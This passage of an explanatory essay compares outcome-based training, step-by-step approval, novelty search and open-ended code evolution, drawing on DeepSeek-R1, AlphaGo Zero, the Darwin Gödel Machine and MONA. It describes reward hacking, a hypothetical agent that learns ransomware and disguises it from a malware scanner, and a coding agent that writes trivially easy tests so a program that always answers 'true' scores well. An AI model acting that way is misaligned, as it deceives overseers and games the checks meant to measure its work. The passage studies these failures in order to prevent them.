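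A few scorers come close to a progress score. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on outcomes to estimate, after each step, the chance of reaching the right answer, then labels the steps by the relative change in that estimate. Suppose a solution turns to an unfamiliar method and the estimate falls from 60% to 30%, a relative change of −50%. If the threshold is −40%, the turn counts as the first error. Every later step also counts as an error, even if the estimate climbs to 95%.

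But the estimate is learned from data on which solutions succeed. It would have fallen less if many solutions in the data had taken the same turn and reached the right answer. A scorer trained this way penalizes detours whose value it hasn't yet learned, so it is most likely to be wrong about unusual ones.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025, had tried process reward models and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a model called R1-Zero, using a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

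R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. The training algorithm then compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each number applies to the whole response, so if a correct response includes a wrong turn, the discovery that it was wrong and a new approach, training reinforces all three.

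Outcome supervision can therefore teach a model to take detours that no overseer would have approved. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and it increasingly reconsidered its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had scored it for doing either. But the same number also reinforces pointless steps in correct responses. And if all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has only a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of 16.

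*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, training on a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished responses, so its objection was mainly to training on them.

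None of DeepSeek's three reasons is that step scores penalize detours. DeepSeek did suspect that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration, but it gave this as a reason for not starting R1-Zero on worked examples. For reasoning tasks, it also avoided learned scorers of final answers, because a model can hack those too. It used rule-based checks instead, which are hard to fool and exist for final answers in mathematics but seldom for intermediate steps. DeepSeek doesn't report a head-to-head comparison, and it cautions that its failure with process reward models doesn't show that they can't work.

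DeepSeek returned to approval-based scoring for tasks where no rule could check the answer. It used learned models to score the finished model, R1, on how helpful and harmless its general responses were. In the second stage of R1's training, it introduced these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This was meant to make the reasoning more readable, but it slightly lowered R1's performance.

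Later work largely supports DeepSeek's concern about hacking. According to *VeriGate* (2026), process reward models can help a model learn more efficiently, but a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. Some developers have responded by deriving step scores from final results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PRIME, a method in which the process scorer learns only from whether final answers are right. Developers can therefore keep updating the scorer as the model changes, which makes it harder to exploit. In *DeepSearch* (2025), the model explores a branching tree of partial solutions during training, and each one gets its own value.

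These methods divide the credit for a good result among the steps. They may well reward a detour once it has led to a good result. But because they depend on the result, they can't replace an overseer in MONA, who has to judge the step without knowing what it led to.

### Can totals teach a model about steps?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that scoring only the outcome, rather than every step, hinders learning less than researchers had thought. An outcome score seems to contain much less information because, if a 50-step solution fails, the learner doesn't know which step caused the failure.

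They consider a learner with a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts at a task of $H$ steps. The record includes the true reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. Their method uses half of the data to find step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in these rewards for the other half and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

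Mistakes in valuing individual steps can cancel out in one path's total and still make other totals wrong. Suppose a task has two possible beginnings, A and B, and two possible endings, C and D, and every path passes through the same state in the middle. If the learner values A one point too high and C one point too low, its total for A followed by C is right. But its total for A followed by D is too high unless it also values D one point too low, and its total for B followed by C is too low unless it also values B one point too high. If it makes all four mistakes, every total is right, and so is the ranking of the four paths.

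The data must include enough of these combinations. Jia and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that collected the data. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average that the learned step rewards predict, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

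$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ means at most, up to a constant factor.

The bound depends on how well the data cover single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect later states, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always makes the same choices takes each chosen option twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. But the policy follows its exact ten-step path 1,024 times as often as that path appears in the data. Researchers had feared that outcome supervision would need data in proportion to the larger number, which doubles with every added step. Jia and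 colleagues show that it needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. They suggest that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms.

The theorem can't show which method explores better, because it takes the data as given. In the earlier example, an untrained lidar agent completed both odd steps of the detour in 1% of its attempts. A policy that always takes the detour would then have a coverage coefficient of about 100. After early training cut the completion rate to 0.09%, the coefficient would be about 1,100, and the learner would need about eleven times as many attempts for the same guarantee. If no attempt in the data takes the detour, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

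The guarantee is also weaker for language models. If each word is a step, the state includes all the text so far, so only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues point out that covering a state then means covering a whole attempt, and the coefficient can again grow exponentially. The theorem also doesn't cover mistaken overseers, because its version of process supervision supplies the true reward for every step.

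Jia and colleagues also show that the advantage function of any policy, however poor, can serve as the reward for each step without changing which policy is best. The advantage $A$ is $Q$, the value of taking an action, minus the value of the current state. Suppose an engineer always gives up on the lidar detour. Giving up with the odd mount fitted leads to a unit of quality 4, and giving up with the housing apart leads to one of quality 3. The direct route leads to quality 7 and the completed detour to quality 10.

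| Step | Direct route, $Q$ | Direct route, $A$ | Detour, $Q$ | Detour, $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Second | 7 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 7 | 0 | 10 | +7 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 17 | +3 |

A learner that adds up the advantages takes the detour, even though the engineer whose scores it uses never would. If it adds up the $Q$-values instead, it takes the direct route, because it counts the engineer's pessimism twice before it reaches the good result. Jia and colleagues prove that $Q$-values can mislead a learner in this way. The result for advantages holds only if the learner counts the whole task. With a horizon of one step, the learner avoids the detour because the detour's first step scores −3.

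### Outcome training can narrow the search

If outcome training let models search freely, we would expect trained models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

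For example, suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves the first in 50% of its attempts and the second in 5%. After training, the model solves the first in 95% of its attempts but never solves the second. Their pass@k scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem. A test with one attempt would barely reveal this loss.

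Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. In their main experiments on mathematics, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. Over one full training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

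Because lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score over many attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved. The trained model's figure was 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing is nearly impossible.

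The loss may occur because training reinforces common methods more often than rare ones. Suppose a model can solve a problem with two methods, and uses one in 30% of its responses and the other in 3%. In a group of 16 responses, the common method appears about five times and the rare one about once in every two groups. Each success earns the same reward, so the common method gets ten times as much reinforcement and may crowd out the rare one, even though the rare one was never scored as a mistake.

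The trained model's less random output accounts for only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues made its output as random as the base model's, it improved slightly but still fell behind the base model over many attempts. Increasing the number of responses per question from 8 to 32 also helped slightly. They found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did let the trained model solve more problems than its base model could.

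This counts against a simple version of the fourth premise, in which systems without step scores are free to find detours, because an outcome-trained model may also settle into familiar routes. But Yue and colleagues tested only outcome rewards, so we don't know whether step scores would have narrowed the search more. An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same base model, one on step scores and one on outcomes, and comparing their pass@k curves.

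Other researchers dispute how far the finding extends. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, crediting training on a planned sequence of problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), whose subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make", cites work on prolonged training and on learning new skills by combining old ones. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could reverse their result, and suggested that better exploration strategies or tasks with many rounds of interaction might help.

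The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, as the idea of combining skills shows. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. The solution was arguably already in the base model, but it was too unlikely for anyone to find by sampling. On long tasks, training that only makes good solutions more likely can therefore give the model what is in practice a new ability.

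There is also some evidence that outcome-trained models explore better than ordinary ones in interactive tasks. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared people and language models in a game about discovering new elements by combining known ones. DeepSeek-R1 performed nearly as well as people. It repeated old combinations less often than traditional language models did, but its new combinations failed more often than those of people or OpenAI's o1. R1 differs from the traditional models in more than its rewards, so outcome training may not explain the improvement.

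### Research agents that choose their own workflow

Long agent tasks would be a better test than mathematics problems because they leave more room for detours, but it is harder to judge whether a single action in them is correct. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers who build process reward models for agents have to estimate the quality of an action from its eventual outcome. Comparing these scores with outcome rewards would therefore compare two ways of using outcomes, and neither involves an overseer who judges actions in advance. There seems to be no direct comparison between such an overseer and outcome rewards in long agent tasks.

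Experiments on automated research offer indirect evidence, since developers can either prescribe how an agent works or let it choose. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes the experiment's score, which runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it reaches its full potential.

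Apart from starting directions that The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls deliberately vague, the agents worked on their own. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports Wen and colleagues' finding that agents without a prescribed workflow outperformed a fixed pipeline. This is perhaps the closest result to the worry that approval penalizes exploration, because a fixed pipeline rules out any detour its designers didn't plan for. But a fixed pipeline is stricter than an overseer, who could approve a change of plan. The free agents could also see from their scores whether a detour had worked. Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers, but The Decoder adds that the results vanished in production, so the agents' advantage may have been partly specific to the test.

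*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a test of a milder form of direction. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated false beliefs. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement an experienced researcher's idea faithfully before they could improve or abandon it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The compulsory starting point may have done little harm because the agents could abandon it after a fair try.

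The agents narrowed their search without anyone penalizing unusual ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used the same general family of methods. The agents could still switch methods, and did so on two other problems when an alternative scored better. Across all ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did.

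In two further experiments, the agents could use a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. This requirement raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The scores the agents were trying to improve were as good as before or better. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so requiring novelty didn't reliably produce methods that worked more widely.

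An overseer checked every experiment in advance. A language model read the agent's code and approved only code that followed three rules: no training data copied from the agent or another leading model, no benchmark data, and no data generated by a larger model. A second check compared the code with the agent's written description. Neither check assessed whether the method looked promising, so an agent could get approval for an idea that seemed hopeless.

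That division of labour worked because benchmarks could measure the results within hours. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that even research tasks that look well defined involve many judgement calls, such as how to design an experiment and interpret the results. Before a reliable score exists, an overseer of such work has to decide whether the agent's approach is promising enough to continue.

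## Whether search without a stated goal yields more capable systems

Even the research agents that chose their own methods were trying to raise a score. The fourth premise is that systems without progress scores find enough detours to be more capable overall. This is easier to test on searches that ignore progress, the best known of which is novelty search.

### How novelty search scores behaviour

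Novelty search evolves candidates in the same way as any other evolutionary program, but selects parents by a different score. The designer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where each robot stopped. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then scores a new behaviour $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

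$$N(x) = \frac{d(x, b_1) + d(x, b_2) + \dots + d(x, b_k)}{k}.$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_k$ are those similar behaviours, and $d$ measures how much two behaviours differ. In the mazes, $d$ is the squared distance between two stopping places.

Take the robot that starts two metres south of its goal, with a wall halfway and a gap six metres to the west. Suppose three earlier robots stopped against the wall, one directly north of the start and the others a metre to either side. With $k = 3$, two new robots would score as follows:

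| Where the new robot stops | Distance from the goal | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Against the wall, north of the start | 1.0 m | 0.7 |
| Six metres west of the start | 6.3 m | 37.7 |

A distance score selects the first robot, and novelty search selects the second, which has stopped just south of the gap. Once several robots have stopped there, the spot no longer earns a high score, so later robots have to go somewhere else to score well, such as through the gap. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal to determine when to stop, but the goal doesn't affect which robots become parents.

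### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared selection by novelty, by closeness to the goal and at random. They kept all the other settings the same. Their medium maze has dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search has to pass through much lower scores before it can succeed. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

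| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, while selection by closeness to the goal needed 56,334. In the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 attempts when it succeeded. Selection by closeness did no better there than random selection, so closeness provided no useful guidance. Novelty search did far better than both, so ignoring a bad score was not the only reason it succeeded.

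These results show that a sensible-looking progress score can ruin a search. They can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and Stanley drew the dead ends into both maps, which *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* describes as deceptive by design. A designer can make the effect as strong as they like. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), for example, selecting for closeness to the goal failed in all 100 runs.

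How common deceptive problems are matters as much as how bad they are. Suppose that search guided by a progress score succeeds in 95% of runs on ordinary problems and novelty search in 50%, while on deceptive problems novelty search leads by 90 percentage points, as it did in the hard maze. Novelty search then succeeds more often overall only if more than a third of all problems are deceptive.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) hypothesize that difficult goals are usually deceptive: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." Testing this would require a sample of ambitious problems that were not chosen for being deceptive.

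Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment is better evidence on this point because the task was not designed to mislead a search. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as possible. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from selection by distance covered 6.8 metres. A distance score can reward a robot for falling as far forward as possible, and more than 40% of the runs that used it settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

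The distance score was a weak baseline, though. Engineers who evolve walking robots usually require a symmetrical or rhythmic gait, or start with an easier version of the task. Lehman and Stanley left out all such help to keep the problem as hard and general as possible. The loss of competitiveness depends on the best available methods, and a better score may close the gap. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) keeps an objective in the same mazes but redesigns it so that varied behaviour emerges as a by-product, and reports results competitive with novelty search.

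Another experiment started from images that people had evolved on the website Picbreeder by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. According to the student paper *NOVELEAT*, Stanley and Woolley made these images the goals of an evolutionary search, which failed to reproduce them at the same level of sophistication. A goal can therefore be a poor guide even to something that a search has already reached. But all the targets were images that Picbreeder's users had happened to find. Users asked in advance for a particular picture would presumably, in most cases, have ended up with something else. Picbreeder also had overseers, since people judged the images at every stage, although it had no fixed goal.

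### Who decides what counts as new

Novelty search did badly when the maze had no outer walls because robots could wander into the empty space around it. Every place they stopped there was new, but getting there took no skill at navigating the maze. A lidar agent rewarded for novelty could likewise read manuals for CD players, then coffee machines, then sewing machines, since each manual would be new.

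Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much irrelevant variation harms novelty search. Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the task was to get the first point from one corner to the opposite one. The other three points had no effect on success. When the novelty score counted only the first point, the search took 63,440 attempts on average. When it also counted two irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed to finish within two million attempts, and 29 failed when it counted all three. One point has 10,000 possible positions, but four points have $10^{16}$ possible arrangements, and the score rewards any that differs enough from those the search has already seen.

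A designer can shrink the problem by treating some behaviours as the same, but they have to choose the right ones. The grid is symmetrical, so each position has a mirror image with equal prospects. When Kistemaker and Whiteson treated mirror images as the same behaviour, the average fell to 27,427 attempts. They then matched positions across the other diagonal, which made the starting corner equivalent to the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

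A good description of behaviour groups together behaviours whose descendants are about equally likely to succeed. Designers can't calculate those chances for a realistic problem, because they would need to know the solution already. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description may be as difficult as solving the original problem. Designers still need less knowledge for novelty search than for a carefully shaped progress score, because they need to know only which features matter, not how those features lead to success.

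In 2011, Cuccu and Gomez also found that selecting for novelty alone worked no better than selecting for an ordinary fitness score on a task with a much larger space of solutions. They had more success using novelty to keep a fitness-based search varied.

Lehman and Stanley had anticipated the worry about large spaces. In one experiment they described each robot by its position at 200 moments (400 numbers), and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest this worked because their method starts with small neural networks, which can't produce very complicated wandering. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest instead that a robot's earlier positions in that maze largely predict where it will stop, so the extra numbers add little irrelevant variation. In the medium maze, where the positions were less closely related, describing the robot by eight positions instead of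 one made the search slower. But in a star-shaped maze eight positions worked much better than one, and Kistemaker and Whiteson couldn't fully explain why.

Supporters also point out that selection by closeness to the goal did no better than free search without the outer walls. This is a fair reply to anyone who recommends going back to the progress score, but the fourth premise holds only if free search does better. Lehman and Stanley later proposed giving a candidate credit for novelty only if it meets a minimum standard of performance. This can speed up the search, but it also brings back a lenient judgement of performance.

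*On the Benefits of Divergent Search for Evolved Representations* argues that novelty search also tends to produce compact solutions that evolution can more easily modify. In the medium maze, successful networks averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 when selection was based on closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley nevertheless warn against concluding that novelty search is better than objective-based search. They expect novelty search to be good at finding approximate solutions, which objective-based search can then refine.

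### AlphaGo Zero kept its goal

People sometimes cite computer Go as proof that systems do better without human guidance. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random moves and learned only from its own games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

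DeepMind had also changed the program's design, so this match doesn't show how much the human examples had held AlphaGo back. For a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network once on human games and once through self-play. The first network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but within a day the self-taught one was the stronger player. As Move 37 had already suggested, an overseer who approved only the moves an expert would make could keep a Go program from reaching its full strength.

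Like MuZero, AlphaGo Zero had a fixed goal, which was to win. In each position it searched ahead, then adjusted its network to favour the moves the search had ranked highest and to predict the winner more accurately. It therefore evaluated every move, but based those evaluations on the results of finished games.

If DeepMind had rewarded new positions instead of wins, the program could have earned plenty of reward without learning to play well. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, so almost any game, however badly played, soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The program would have been in much the same situation as the robots outside the maze.

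AlphaGo Zero is evidence for removing human judgement of moves when an exact rule can decide who has won. It is less direct evidence against approval, because AlphaGo learned by imitating human moves, whereas an overseer can approve a move they would never have thought of.

### An archive of coding agents

Some recent systems have a goal but don't require progress at every step. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one that starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive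 can be picked.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on problems in existing software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements seem fairly general. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model inside the SWE-bench agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

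Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is probably the clearest example of a useful detour in a modern AI system, though a system that discarded them might have produced an equally good agent another way.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that kept no archive and always modified its most recent working agent. It did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made every later improvement harder. This comparison shows the benefit of being able to return to earlier agents, but it isn't a good test of progress scores, because the version without the archive also accepted setbacks and couldn't undo them. An overseer who rewards only progress is more like a system that always modifies the best agent so far.

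The Darwin Gödel Machine is also not fully open-ended. A benchmark scores every agent that can edit code, and the score affects which agents become parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system, Hyperagents, makes the self-modification procedure editable too.

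*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a whole *clade*, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This is close to what Kistemaker and Whiteson thought a novelty score should reflect. A weak agent with successful descendants could do well on this measure, so the measure may undervalue detours less, though the search is still guided by a score.

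### Comparisons at equal cost

Other systems use language models to evolve programs that solve a fixed problem. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares several ways to choose the program that the model modifies next. Hill climbing, which builds on the best program so far, improved quickly and then levelled off. Results kept improving with a method that favoured good programs but didn't always choose the best one. Random choice did worst. We would expect this pattern if search benefits from both detours and some guidance.

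Much simpler searches can do about as well for the same money. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each for nine mathematical problems, with the same family of models and the same minimal instructions. The first method, which asked for many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and asked for new ones. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

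The second method uses progress scores only to choose a winner at the end, so it is close to a search without them. Its results suggest that such a search can be competitive on these problems, and that choosing parents in a sophisticated way may add little. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so luck may have affected individual comparisons.

The largest improvement came from changing the problem. Earlier searches had lowered one mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a drop roughly 20 times as large. People had to make this change, though a search without a stated goal might be expected to find it. Gideoni and colleagues therefore call the open-endedness of current systems "confined".

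Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that earlier comparisons gave evolutionary systems an unfair advantage. Researchers usually let each method try the same number of programs. But an evolutionary system has to show the model earlier programs each time, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) as an independent attempt.

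Oved and colleagues reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Repeated edits kept improving good programs for this problem.

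Independent attempts can't build on earlier programs, so they can't reach a solution by a detour through one. The small differences on the other four tasks suggest that such detours mattered little there, at least within the budgets tested. Larger budgets might favour evolution, because its results were still improving when those of independent attempts had nearly levelled off.

The final scores could also be misleading. In a task about scheduling database transactions, one method evolved a program that scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule all 300, the method's advantage over independent attempts fell to about 2%.

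### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would give an approval-trained system and an open-ended one the same starting model, instructions and range of possible solutions. The instructions alone can change the result. ShinkaEvolve reached the same strong solution to a circle-packing problem in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt that Gideoni and colleagues wrote.

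The two systems would also need equal budgets, including the cost of the overseer. Suppose it costs $100 to build and test a new coding agent and $5 to judge a proposal for one. With $1,000, an open-ended system can test ten proposals. If an overseer approves one proposal in four, each test costs $120 including the judging, so the approval-based system can run only eight tests, chosen from 32 proposals. This is a good use of the money if the overseer can recognize promising ideas. But if the overseer mostly rejects detours, all eight tests may be of the same kind of idea.

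The final measure has to be independent of both systems. Judging by the overseer's approval would favour the approval-trained system, and judging by novelty would favour the other. Neither system should train on the final tests, and someone should check the winning solutions for exploits. The result should also include failed and harmful runs, because the fourth premise is about overall capability, not just the best discovery. The tasks should be a sample of useful work, not chosen for being deceptive, with enough runs of each to rule out luck.

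A third system that learns from outcomes and has a fixed goal would help the comparison. If it did as well as the open-ended system, the advantage would come from removing the overseer's judgement of steps, as in Go, rather than from removing the goal.

None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which has a fixed reward. Zhang and colleagues compared their archive-based system with versions that lacked one of its parts, and no overseer approved or rejected the agents' proposals in advance. A developer could run a small version of the test by adding such an overseer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Because the language model's weights stay frozen in that system, the test would show which detours an overseer rejects but not whether a model trained on those judgements would stop proposing them.

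## What penalizing off-goal actions prevents

An overseer who penalizes strange steps will reject some harmful ones along with useful detours. How much capability is worth giving up for this protection depends on how often harmful steps come up and how much damage they would do.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money by operating a computer. It discovers on its own that it can earn a lot by emailing people ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay. Training for profit reinforces whatever raises profit, so the search that might find a clever new business can also find extortion.

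A basic scanner for malicious code would probably catch this agent. But suppose the developers penalize the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, and otherwise train it as before. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up ransomware or by disguising it, but only disguising it keeps the profit. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They expect that an agent trained with MONA would not learn the disguise, because even an overseer who had never thought of this trick would see no reason to prefer disguised code.

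### Telling a discovery from a hack

The overseer in MONA can avoid rewarding a bad step without working out what is wrong with it. David Lindner of the MONA team told Filan that steps that set up a hack will often look very weird for the task. An overseer who misses the hack may still see no reason to score such a step above an ordinary one, and then the agent has no incentive to learn to take that step.

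An overseer may react the same way to the lidar agent's day with the CD-player manuals. But if overseers approved strange steps because some of them turn out to be useful, they would also approve more hacks.

Suppose an agent could learn ten strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Nine would gain 10 each, and the tenth would lose 200. An agent that learned all ten would lose 110 overall, so blocking them all is better, even though most are good. If the tenth lost only 20, allowing all ten would gain 70. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that the choice depends on how much good and harm novel strategies can do, and on how likely the agent is to learn each kind.

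An overseer who can tell good strategies from bad ones doesn't have to make this choice. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks experts can tell them apart more often than AlphaGo's Move 37 suggests. When Lee Sedol returned to the board and saw the move, he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it, and the commentators partly understood it after seeing it. Other strange moves by Go programs often make sense to people who look ten moves ahead, in a game that lasts about 200. Lindner agreed that a team of experts might approve such a move after debating it.

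In Go, though, an expert judging a strange move only has to ask whether it helps to win, while the overseer of the money-making agent has to ask both whether an action would make money and where that money would come from.

### Tests that are too easy to fail

Overseers often can't fully check an agent's work, so they rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues reproduced this problem on a small scale in a coding experiment. Their agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, acted in two steps.

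In the first step, the AI system reads a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles from the lengths of its sides. It then writes ten tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. A fixed language model checks whether each input is valid and each expected output is right. A test earns 1 point if it passes both checks, 0.3 if it passes only one, and 0 if it passes neither. The set's score is the average. The instructions don't ask the checking model to assess whether the ten tests cover the problem.

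In the second step, the agent sees the problem and its own tests and writes a program. Its reward is the share of those tests the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The score for the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Each problem also came with ten to twenty separate tests, which Farquhar and colleagues kept out of training and used to measure how good the programs really were.

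In the triangle problem, the agent could write ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides. Every test would be correct, and a program that always answers "true" would pass them all. The table compares this strategy with honest work, using the experiment's scoring rules but invented results:

| | Varied tests, real program | Easy tests, program that always answers "true" |
|---|---|---|
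| Score for the tests, after weighting | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Share of its own tests passed | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Deduction for length | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Total reward | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| Held-out tests passed | 90% | 50% |

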